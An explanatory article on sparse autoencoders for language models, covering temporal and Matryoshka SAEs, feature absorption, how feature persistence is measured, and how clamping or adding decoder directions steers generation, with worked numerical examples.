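# Temporal features in sparse autoencoders and their use for steering language models during generation

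## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and how is one used to steer a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activations into a large number of separate features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a particular word. A standard SAE processes each word of a text on its own, and most of its features switch on and off from one word to the next. Since 2025 several research groups have trained SAEs with temporal features, which stay on or change only gradually over a whole passage. One proposed use for these is steering, in which someone holds a feature on while the model generates text, and the text drifts towards that feature's subject. Whether temporal features suit this better than ordinary ones depends on what a feature is and how holding one on changes the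 model's activations.

Sparse autoencoders grew out of decades of work on sparse coding, and researchers began using them on models with billions of parameters around mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one and appends it, and the process repeats until the rule picks an end marker. Most language models are transformers, which are made of layers. Each token position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers in order, and each layer reads from it and writes to it. This vector has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model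 from Google that much of this research uses.

Information in a transformer of this kind flows only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the residual stream cannot yet encode whether the word means a pub or a rod, because the later words are not available at that position. For the same reason, the vectors at earlier tokens do not change while the model generates later ones. Altering the residual stream at one token can affect every token after it but none before it.

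### From an activation vector to features

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher learns little from its value. The common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction, and that these directions overlap somewhat. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions.

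Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a long list a of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets most activations to zero and leaves the rest positive. The list of activations is much longer than x; an SAE for Gemma 2 2B commonly has about 16,000 features. Each feature f has an activation a_f and a decoder direction d_f, which is one column of W_dec. The rebuilt vector x̂ is a constant plus the sum of the decoder directions of the few active features, each multiplied by its activation.

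Training pulls in two directions. The SAE should rebuild x closely, and it should do so with few active features, so the classic loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(a)

where S grows as the list becomes less sparse and λ sets the exchange rate. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations for S. That penalises large activations as well as numerous ones, and so it shrinks them and harms the reconstruction. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps the k largest activations at every token. This fixes the count exactly, including at tokens that need fewer features or more.

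In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) loosened this limit by sharing the budget across a batch. For a batch of n tokens, their method keeps the n × k largest activations. With their batch size of 4,096 and k = 32, it keeps 131,072 activations. Some tokens had only one active feature, while others had more than 80. Those with the fewest were mostly the marker that opens each text, whose vector holds little information. When the SAE is in use, there is no batch to share the budget across, so a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold as the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept.

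Two of the temporal methods, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), keep this mechanism with k = 20. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also subtracts the decoder's constant from x before encoding.

The equations and loss described so far do not compare a token with its neighbours. A feature can still stay active over many tokens, because the vector at each token carries information from the preceding text, but the training objective does not encourage this. The threshold can even make a steady signal look erratic, since a feature whose value hovers around the threshold will switch on and off even though the underlying vector barely changes.

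### Gaps in general features, and the Matryoshka SAE

Sparsity can keep a feature off at tokens where it should fire, which directly affects its persistence. Suppose an SAE has one feature for female names and another for the name "Lily". Both should fire at the token "Lily". But if the Lily feature's decoder direction already includes the "female name" component, the SAE can switch the general feature off there and rebuild the vector just as well with one fewer active feature. The general feature then represents "all female names except Lily", a problem called feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, the general feature disappears and only its special cases remain.

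*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example of this in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. A 300-feature SAE had a feature that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. In a story about Lily, the larger SAE's general feature therefore turns off whenever her name appears.

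Their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, orders the features and requires the first ones to manage without the rest. The designer picks a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, and the loss adds up one reconstruction error for each:

Σ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first mᵢ features)‖²

If the Lily feature comes late in the order, the reconstruction from the first m₁ features doesn't use it. That reconstruction therefore needs the general feature at the token "Lily", and switching the general feature off would make it worse. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a specific feature appears only together with its more general parent. In the standard SAE, the parent turned off whenever one of its children was present, but in the Matryoshka SAE it stayed on. The Matryoshka SAE's overall reconstruction is slightly worse than the standard SAE's.

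*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it. Bhalla and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE as a baseline, and it still had a mean absorption fraction of 0.22 on a standard test, where zero means no absorption.

The Temporal SAE (T-SAE) is a Matryoshka SAE with two sizes. The first 20 per cent of its features must reconstruct x on their own, and the full set must reconstruct it more accurately. The first group are called high-level features and the rest low-level. Temporal training applies only to the high-level features.

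### How a feature gets its name

Training produces numbered features without names. Because there are thousands of them, researchers use another language model to describe them, a practice called automated interpretability. In the version that Bhalla and colleagues use, Llama 3.3 70B is given text excerpts on which a feature is active and writes a description. The same model is then given a mix of excerpts, only some of which activate the feature, and sorts them using only the description. The share it sorts correctly is the feature's score. Features from their baseline SAEs on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.83 on average, but Bhalla and colleagues warn that describing and scoring are both very noisy and depend on the model used as the judge.

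A description based on the excerpts with the strongest activations is riskier still. The feature's weaker activations may be far more numerous and can concern something else. The top excerpts also can't show what a feature excludes. For a feature that responds to all female names except Lily, they would contain names like Mary, Jane and Sarah, and anyone would label it "female names". Jørgensen and Hansen also cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues from 2021 in which the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the dataset that supplied the examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the concepts for *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, from Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled SAE features, and found that its automatic labels skewed towards single tokens rather than more abstract concepts. An ordinary feature may therefore seem local to a token partly because of how it was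 labelled.

Jørgensen and Hansen label features without a language model, by matching them to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature counts as present in a post if it is active at more than a certain share of the tokens. It is matched to a tag only if it is present in most posts with that tag and in few others, so a feature that is absent from many of the tagged posts scores badly. Even an accurate label of this kind describes only the texts that activate the feature. Steering uses the feature's decoder direction, and only an experiment can show how that direction affects the model's output.

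### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simpler way to steer is to add a fixed multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream at each chosen token:

x′ = x + α d_f

Wu and colleagues set the steering strength α to the feature's largest recorded activation multiplied by a factor, so a factor of 1 matches the strongest activation recorded naturally. SAE training often fixes decoder directions at length 1, which makes α the length of the vector added to the model's activations.

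Clamping a feature means encoding x with the SAE, computing the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, overwriting the feature's activation a_f with a chosen value c, decoding, and adding e back. Without the last step, the model would lose everything that the SAE fails to capture. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, for example, account for only about three quarters of the variance in its activations.

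This form of steering became widely known in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic clamped features inside the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Later papers credit the procedure to them.

The two methods are closer than they look. Changing one activation from a_f to c changes the decoder's output by (c − a_f) d_f and by nothing else, so

x′ = x̂ + (c − a_f) d_f + e

and because x̂ + e is the original x,

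x′ = x + (c − a_f) d_f

The other features, the constant and the error cancel, so clamping feature f to c is the same as adding its decoder direction multiplied by c minus its current activation.

An example with two dimensions and two features shows the cancellation. Let the decoder directions be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with no constant term, and let the vector at some token be x = (4, 3). Suppose the encoder gives activations of 2 and 3. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4), and the error is (0.2, 0.6). Clamping the second feature to 5 changes the decoder's output to 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4), and adding the error back gives (5.2, 4.6). This differs from x by (1.2, 1.6), which is (5 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8). Plain addition with α = 5 would instead add (3, 4) to x, giving (7, 7).

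The table below shows the push along the decoder direction for three starting activations. The last column shows a variant that Wu and colleagues also tried, which raises the activation to the target only if it starts lower.

| Activation before steering | Adding with α = 5 | Clamping to 5 | Clamping to at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 3 | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| 7 | +5 | −2 | 0 |

Clamping adds less where the feature is already active, and subtracts where the feature's activation exceeds the target. For a feature that is off at nearly every token, clamping to c and adding with α = c are almost the same intervention. But for a feature that is naturally on through much of a passage, clamping makes the smaller change. This is one reason to expect the choice of method to matter more for temporal features than for ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues found clamping worse than addition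 on average for ordinary features.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp each feature to its own value, from 100 to 575, while Bhalla and colleagues try strengths from 10 to 15,000. Bhalla and colleagues describe "increasing the activation" before decoding and adding back the error, which could mean setting the activation to the given strength or raising it by that amount. As derived above, the two readings differ by the feature's natural activation at each token.

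### Where to steer, and how to judge the result

Steering also requires choosing which tokens to modify: those in the prompt, those the model generates, or both. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token, including the start-of-text token. Steering the prompt changes the vectors that all later computation draws on, so it can affect the answer even if the answer's own tokens are not steered. Steering only the generated tokens leaves the model's processing of the prompt unchanged, but each steered token still affects the ones that follow. In most experiments, the feature stays on at a constant setting across all the steered tokens, but an ordinary feature seldom behaves this way in natural text.

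Another language model usually grades the text that a steered model writes. Wu and colleagues give the steered model ordinary instructions, let it generate up to 128 tokens, and have GPT-4o mini award 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: whether the target concept is present, whether the answer addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0. For example, a fluent text full of the concept that ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2, which gives an overall score of 0, whereas the ordinary average would be 1.33. They pick the steering strength on one half of the instructions and report the score on the other half, so that a lucky setting does not inflate the result.

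Bhalla and colleagues use Llama 3.3 70B, with some checking by hand, to grade the presence of the concept and coherence, each from 0 to 3. They do not grade instruction-following, and in their printed examples the model just continues the words "We find". Their coherence scale gives highly repetitive text a 1, so text that repeats one relevant word can still score above 0 on both scales.

In both schemes the judge looks for the concept named in the feature's label, so a wrong or oddly narrow label makes the steering look worse. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this for one of their comparisons. Their own SAE has a feature labelled "hope and related words", while the nearest match in a public SAE from Neuronpedia is labelled "concepts related to role models and examples of hope". A steered text about hope would easily fit the first label but only partly fit the second.

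## Do ordinary features persist from one token to the next?

Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one of its SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, feature 11795 is labeled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". Bhalla and colleagues open their paper with this feature to illustrate a general complaint that SAEs find many features for single words or punctuation marks and few that follow what a passage is about. Such a feature activates at most about once per sentence.

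Their contrasting example is the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy". A feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while one for plural nouns should activate only at "plants".

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give similar examples from the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They listed the features of an ordinary SAE that were most active over a whole reply. For a 351-token outline of a blog post about car safety, the list included a feature for the word "design" and its inflections and another for outline markers such as bullets, but nothing about cars. However, they picked their examples by hand to show a contrast with their own method, and one example suggests that an ordinary feature can persist. For a sentence about neurons, the same SAE had a feature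 labeled as covering neuroscience vocabulary "across entire responses".

Ordinary SAEs contain some topic features, but these may not stay active steadily. Der and colleagues say that these features commonly fire at scattered positions, but give no figure for how often. Bhalla and colleagues spliced together a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics exam question and part of the Bhagavad Gita, and plotted the most active features of a Matryoshka SAE. The activations fluctuated almost from token to token. The same features were also active in all three passages, so they did not indicate where the subject changed.

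One possible explanation is that the language model holds no steady representation of the topic. The other, which Bhalla and colleagues favour, is that the model holds one but the SAE breaks it up. Measurements of the residual stream can help distinguish the two.

### The independence prior

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to the loss that SAEs minimise. Over a text of T tokens, training adds up one reconstruction error and one sparsity penalty per token:

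Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ S(aₜ) )

Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable feature activations under a particular statistical model. In that model the sparsity penalty acts as a prior, which is a statement of how probable each set of activations is before anyone looks at the data. A penalty of λS(a) corresponds to a prior probability proportional to exp(−λS(a)). Since the penalties add, the probabilities multiply:

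P(a₁, …, a_T) ∝ exp(−λS(a₁)) × … × exp(−λS(a_T))

The prior multiplies probabilities across tokens as if the tokens were independent, so a feature has the same chance of being active at token 101 whether or not it was active at token 100. The factors also have the same form at every position, so the expected number of active features is the same at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth.

Suppose S is the sum of the activations and a feature has an activation of 2 at ten tokens. The penalty is 20λ whether those tokens are consecutive or scattered over a thousand, so the loss neither discourages nor encourages persistence.

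The proof covers four common designs: SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations, SAEs that penalise the number of active features, TopK and BatchTopK. TopK fits the description most literally, and BatchTopK fits it more loosely because its tokens share a budget. Lubana and colleagues convert this shared budget into a fixed penalty per active feature, so each token again contributes its own separate term. After training, BatchTopK replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold, which also applies to each token separately.

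Strong evidence can override an SAE's prior, so if the residual stream strongly indicates the same topic at fifty tokens in a row, the SAE can activate the same feature at all fifty. This can fail when the SAE has too few active features to describe the activations fully. Suppose the activations in some region can vary in m independent ways, and the SAE can use K features at a time. Lubana and colleagues prove that if K is no larger than m and the reconstruction is still accurate, some neighbouring points must have different sets of active features, which they call support switching.

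In the simplest case, activations lie on a circle centred on the origin, and the SAE may use only one feature at a time. A single feature can reconstruct only points along its own direction, so the SAE needs many features, each covering a short arc, to reconstruct the whole circle accurately. Two points just either side of a boundary between arcs are nearly identical but have no feature in common. If the residual stream moved slowly around such a circle during a passage, the features would switch abruptly even though nothing abrupt had happened in the model.

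### Measurements of real activations

Lubana and colleagues tested whether real activations look independent over time in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using samples from the Pile, a large public text collection.

The most direct of their measurements projects a token's vector onto the space spanned by the vectors before it, which gives the part that a weighted sum of those vectors can reproduce. With 500 preceding tokens, this part accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance. By chance alone, 500 unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22 per cent of a vector that pointed at random, and the chance share is probably larger for real activations because they concentrate in fewer directions. Even so, 80 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that each token's vector is independent of the ones before it.

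They also computed the cosine similarity between each token's vector and those from 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In both models, the similarity depended on how far into the text the tokens were, as well as on the distance between them. The process is therefore not stationary, meaning that its statistics change over the course of a text.

A further measurement concerns the number of dimensions in use. For each position, they took vectors from many different texts, scaled them to length 1 and computed

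dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between vectors from two different texts)

If the vectors point along k perpendicular directions equally often, two of them match with probability 1/k and otherwise have a similarity of zero, so the average similarity is 1/k and the formula gives k. The formula's value rose steadily with position in the text, but it stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text.

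They conclude that later tokens need more features than earlier ones, which a fixed budget cannot supply, but the measurement does not quite establish this. In the example with k directions, each vector lies along one of them and needs only one feature, however large k is. The formula counts the directions in use across a collection of texts, and texts can differ more after 400 tokens than after four. The rise is good evidence that activations are not stationary, but weaker evidence that any single token exceeds the SAE's budget.

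Lubana and colleagues then examined how much of the slow-moving signal reaches an SAE's features. They trained three ordinary kinds of SAE on a billion tokens and applied them to short children's stories. They split the model's activations into a slow component, covering the lowest tenth of the frequency range, and a fast component, covering the rest. Each held about half the signal's strength. They then scored how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens' feature activations matched the pattern in each component, with 1 meaning identical. The SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 against the slow component and 0.54 against the fast one.

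The features therefore reflect both components, but the fast one more. When the researchers grouped tokens by their active features, the groups tended to contain the same word from different parts of the story, such as occurrences of "and", rather than tokens from the same event. The stories were about 100 tokens long, so this experiment cannot show what happens over several pages.

The mismatch may also depend on the layer. Lubana and colleagues developed Temporal Feature Analysis, which separates the part of an activation that is predictable from context from the part that is new. The predictable part dominated in the middle layers, but no longer did about four-fifths of the way through Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the independence prior might suit deeper layers better.

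### Persistence of individual features

A correlation between whole vectors could come mostly from a handful of long-lived features, even if the rest were short-lived. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Haoyan Luo, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Mateja Jamnik measured persistence for each feature separately. They used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open research model, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For both models they trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with no temporal term in the loss.

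Their measure looks at the residual stream itself and not at the SAE's later activations. Let pₜ = d_f · xₜ be the projection of the residual stream onto the decoder direction of feature f, scaled to length 1. The empirical persistence of the feature after τ tokens is

R(τ) = (average p at τ tokens after f was active − overall average p) / (average p where f is active − overall average p)

For example, suppose the projection averages 1 over all text, 5 at tokens where the feature is active, and 3 at positions sixteen tokens later. Then R(16) = (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so half the extra signal remains. A value of 1 means all of it remains, and 0 means the projection has returned to its average over all text.

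Features would show some persistence even if the model didn't track the topic, because neighbouring words in a sentence depend on one another. To isolate this effect, Luo and his co-authors built a control text by shuffling sentences from different Pile documents so that no two adjacent sentences came from the same document. Each sentence still reads normally, but its topic doesn't carry over to the next.

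In both kinds of text, median persistence was high one token after activation. In natural documents it then fell slowly and remained clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In shuffled text it reached roughly zero well before that. Power-law fits, with R(τ) proportional to τ^−β, gave β ≈ 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled text. On these curves, each doubling of the distance leaves about 80 per cent of the persistence in natural text but only about 54 per cent in shuffled text. After 64 tokens, persistence is about 26 per cent of its one-token value in natural text and 2 or 3 per cent in shuffled text.

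The result held for both models and both kinds of SAE, so ordinary features get some persistence from the documents they occur in. The amount varies widely from feature to feature. The analysis excludes the rarest features, those active fewer than 256 times.

R(τ) does not isolate a signal that the model carries forward. A document about whales will mention whales again, and each new mention raises the average even if the signal vanished in between. Decoder directions also overlap, so part of what persists along a feature's direction may come from other features. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, activating the second feature at 5 adds 3 to the projection onto the first.

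These ambiguities matter less for steering than for interpretation, because steering pushes the residual stream along the decoder direction whatever else contributes to it. In natural text, the typical signal along that direction fades over tens or hundreds of tokens, but steering at a constant strength prevents it from fading.

### Do past activations improve the reconstruction?

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* includes a second experiment, called context correction, which looks for persistent information that the SAE misses. It adds each feature's activation from τ tokens earlier to the current reconstruction, multiplied by a weight w_f:

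x̂ₜ (corrected) = x̂ₜ + Σ_f w_f a_f(t − τ) d_f

The researchers fitted one weight per feature on 200 documents and measured the reconstruction error on 100 others. The table shows how much of the SAE's remaining error the correction removed and how many features had a positive weight at a distance of one token.

| Model | SAE | Error removed, 1 token back | Error removed, further back | Features with positive weight |
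|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (32 tokens) | 76.2% |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (32 tokens) | 91.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (16 tokens) | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (16 tokens) | 81.9% |

As a control, the weights were fitted again to reconstruct the natural documents, but using past activations from shuffled text. The error went up very slightly instead of down. The improvement therefore depends on having the true preceding text.

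Context correction removes only 0.4 per cent of the error left by the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Since the SAE accounts for 73 per cent of the variance, this recovers only about a tenth of one per cent of the total. Persistence itself may not be small, because the current vector contains information from earlier tokens and the SAE has already encoded much of it. Context correction can only detect persistent information that the SAE left out, and only if it lies along the direction of a feature that was active exactly τ tokens earlier.

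The positive weights are more informative than the size of the gain. For most features, a recent activation predicts that the SAE's current reconstruction contains too little of that feature's direction. The average weight was between 0.07 and 0.09, so the best correction adds back about 7 to 9 per cent of the previous token's activation.

### Steady signals and flickering activations

The slow decay of R(τ) and the flickering that Bhalla and colleagues plotted can both hold, because they concern different quantities. R(τ) measures the signal along the decoder direction in the residual stream, whereas the plots show feature activations after the encoder and threshold are applied.

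Suppose the threshold is 2 and the encoder computes 2.3, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 and 2.2 for a feature at five successive tokens. The SAE records 2.3, 0, 2.1, 0 and 2.2. The encoder's value changes by at most 0.4 between tokens, but the recorded activation changes by more than 2 each time. This thresholding would also help explain the positive weights in the context-correction test, because the SAE drops values just under the threshold and a recent activation suggests that some of that signal is still there.

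Feature absorption can produce the same gap even when no value is near the threshold. At the token "Lily", for example, the general feature for female names turns off, but the residual stream still has a strong projection onto that feature's decoder direction. The gap may also come from support switching, where two neighbouring tokens with almost the same content activate different features.

Neither experiment shows how much of the flicker comes from each cause. R(τ) averages over later tokens where the feature is active again and those where it is off, so it does not isolate the strength of the signal where the feature is off.

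Flicker can cause clamping to make a steady signal uneven. Clamping the feature in the threshold example to 5 adds 2.7, 5, 2.9, 5 and 2.8 at the five tokens, because the intervention subtracts only the recorded activation from 5. If the encoder's values reflect how much of the feature is present, the total alternates between 5 and nearly 7. Adding a fixed multiple of the decoder direction avoids this.

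When steering simply adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, the feature's recorded activations don't matter once someone has chosen the steering strength. An ordinary feature whose activation flickers from token to token would steer exactly as well as a smooth feature with the same decoder direction. Training for persistence can therefore improve this kind of steering only if it produces better decoder directions or makes useful ones easier to find.

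## How does a Temporal SAE learn features that change smoothly?

The Temporal SAE (T-SAE), which Bhalla and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, differs from an ordinary SAE only during training. After training, the encoder computes a token's feature activations from that token's vector alone. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which uses the T-SAE as a baseline, describes the T-SAE's training objective as changing how features relate across tokens while still teaching the network to reproduce individual token states. So if a T-SAE feature stays active through a passage, the residual stream must contain something steady across those tokens that the encoder learned to detect during training.

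### Slow and fast variables

The method starts from a simplified account of how people produce language, which an earlier version of the work, *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability*, also used. A speaker's choice of the next token depends on the text so far and on two sets of hidden variables. The high-level variables h cover what does not depend on the particular token, such as meaning and intent. The low-level variables l cover what belongs to that token, such as a word's grammatical gender. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the language model's vector at token t encodes both:

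xₜ = g(hₜ, lₜ)

Here g is invertible, so xₜ determines both sets of variables. They add two more assumptions. The first is that h stays roughly the same at every token of a sequence. The second is that h alone gives the vector to within some error ε, while l supplies the rest:

‖g(hₜ, 0) − xₜ‖ ≤ ε

The first assumption cannot hold exactly, because a long text changes subject. But T-SAE training compares only adjacent tokens, and the assumption is much safer for those. The division into two sets is also crude, because neither set fits information that lasts a sentence or a paragraph, although ordinary features vary widely in how long they persist.

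Der and colleagues chose not to train for smoothness because ordinary topic features often fire at scattered positions. However, thresholding or feature absorption could cause that scatter even when the underlying signal is steady.

### The two reconstruction terms

With a dictionary of 16,384 features, the 20:80 split gives about 3,277 high-level features and 13,107 low-level ones. The first two terms of the loss are Matryoshka reconstruction errors. L_H is the error when reconstructing from the high-level features alone, and L_L is the error when using all features.

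L_H corresponds to the second assumption because it trains the high-level features to approximate xₜ on their own. L_L then trains the low-level features to capture what the high-level features miss. No loss term requires the low-level features to change quickly, but if the high-level features have specialised in what adjacent tokens share, most of what they miss is specific to single tokens.

### The contrastive loss

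The third term makes the high-level features consistent over time. Let zₜ be the list of high-level activations at token t. The loss compares two such lists by their cosine similarity. Because feature activations are never negative, the similarity ranges from 0, when the lists have no active feature in common, to 1, when their activations have the same proportions.

Each training batch holds N pairs of adjacent tokens, drawn from many texts and shuffled. For the later token of pair i, the loss computes its similarity s_ij to the earlier token of every pair j in the batch, including its own:

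row loss for i = −ln( exp(s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij) )

The similarity within the pair, s_ii, is the matched one, and all the others are mismatched. The row loss falls when the matched similarity rises or when a mismatched one falls. A second set of terms does the same in the other direction, comparing each earlier token with all the later ones. The total is

loss = L_H + L_L + α × (average row loss + average column loss)

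with the reconstruction terms summed over the batch and α = 1.

Take a batch of three pairs in which both mismatched similarities in a row are 0.1. If the matched similarity is 0.9, the fraction inside the logarithm is

e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^0.1) ≈ 2.46 / 4.67 ≈ 0.53

and the row loss is −ln 0.53, or about 0.64. The table compares this with three other cases.

| High-level features | Matched similarity | Mismatched similarities | Row loss |
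|---|---|---|---|
| Steady within a text, different between texts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Unsteady within a text | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Constant everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Best possible case | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

The third row shows why the loss needs mismatched pairs. If the loss rewarded only similarity between adjacent tokens, features that took the same value at every token of every text would minimize it. With mismatched pairs in the denominator, these constant features give a fraction of one third and a loss of ln 3, which is higher than the loss for the unsteady features.

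The reconstruction terms would rule out complete constancy anyway, since constant features can reconstruct only one vector. But they might still allow a few features with large constant activations to dominate the cosine similarity, and the rest could then switch on and off with little effect on it. This doesn't lower the contrastive loss, because a constant component raises the mismatched similarities along with the matched one.

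For a large batch with low mismatched similarities, the row loss is roughly

ln N − (matched similarity) + (average mismatched similarity)

Bhalla and colleagues propose trying a linear loss of this kind in future work. The standard contrastive loss comes from networks whose vectors can point in opposite directions, but vectors of non-negative activations cannot.

The loss formula does not include topic. Two passages about genetics in the same batch count as mismatched, so the loss favours features that distinguish them. Anything that stays the same within a passage can lower the loss, including its language, its formatting or the author's style.

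Cosine similarity also ignores the overall level of the activations. If two features have activations of 4 and 2 at one token and 2 and 1 at the next, the similarity is 1 even though both activations have halved. The loss trains the relative activations of the high-level features to stay the same from token to token, but doesn't train any feature to keep a constant value.

### Probes for topic, context and part of speech

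Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with BatchTopK and two-level Matryoshka SAEs as baselines. The T-SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the baselines did, explaining 94 per cent of the variance on Pythia, against 95 for both baselines, and 75 per cent on Gemma, against 75 and 76. Its automated interpretability score on Pythia was 0.81, against 0.83 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.85 for BatchTopK, while on Gemma all three scored 0.83. The gaps on Pythia are small compared with the standard deviation across features, which was about 0.16.

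To find out what the features represent, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from feature activations. The texts were exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and each question supplied its last 20 tokens. Every token had three labels:

- the subject of the question, such as European history, which stood for topic
- the number of the question, which stood for context
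- the token's part of speech, which stood for syntax

Some probes used all the features, while others used only the 1, 5, 10 or 20 features whose average activation differed most between the classes.

T-SAE features predicted topic and context clearly better than baseline SAE features did, and predicted part of speech equally well or only slightly worse. The same pattern held on both models and on two other datasets, one from Wikipedia and one of web pages sorted by domain.

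The context result is less surprising than the topic result, because the contrastive loss trains the SAE to give similar features to tokens from the same text and different features to tokens from different texts, which is almost what the context probe tests. The topic result may partly follow from the context result, because each question belongs to a single subject. If tokens from the same question appear in both the training and the test data, a probe that identifies the question also gets the subject right.

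Probes on each group separately show that the split was only partial. The high-level features held more information about topic and context than the low-level ones, but both groups predicted part of speech about equally well. So the T-SAE concentrates slowly changing information in the high-level group without removing quickly changing information from it. In the Matryoshka SAE, the first group provided nearly all the predictive information for topic, context and part of speech.

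### Spliced texts

On the passage spliced from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the *Bhagavad Gita*, the T-SAE's dominant features changed where the subject did, unlike the Matryoshka SAE's. A feature labelled "Worship and spiritual practices" was active during the *Bhagavad Gita*.

A second splice joined a biology question about a herbicide, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and an algebra question about abelian groups. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the eight most active features, which again changed at the boundaries between texts and stayed fairly level within them. During the biology question, however, some activations rose and fell once for each answer option.

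Some features kept firing in unrelated text after their own passage had ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains earlier context and that the T-SAE reveals it. The encoder's design supports this reading because the encoder has no memory of its own, so a feature that stays active must be responding to something in the current token's vector. When a feature stays active after a change of subject, its smooth activation is therefore a sign of what the model has recently read, which may differ from what the current sentence is about.

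These plots show only the strongest features on two selected texts. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo and his co-authors ran a similar test on a T-SAE they trained themselves. They joined four sentences from different MMLU subjects, subtracted the average over the whole text from the high-level activations in Gemma 2 2B, and compared every pair of tokens. Similarity was 0.14 higher for tokens from the same subject than for tokens from different subjects. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs showed almost no difference, so the T-SAE separated the subjects better, though weakly. In a plot of tokens from five subjects, the T-SAE's high-level features separated European history but left the other four mixed.

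### Variations on the training

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the Pythia training, changing one part at a time. The table gives each variant's difference from the normal T-SAE. The three probe columns show the change in performance with five features on MMLU. A negative smoothness figure means smoother high-level features.

| Change | Variance explained | Features in use | Smoothness score | Topic | Context | Part of speech |
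|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random earlier one | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Split 50:50 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Split 10:90 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared difference in place of the contrastive loss | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

In the first variation, the partner came from anywhere in the preceding 24 tokens. Features have to stay similar for longer to satisfy this loss. They became better at identifying the question and worse at identifying the part of speech, while their ability to identify the topic hardly changed. This fits a loss that rewards telling passages apart, whether or not they share a subject. The smoothness score did not change at all, even though what the features represented shifted substantially.

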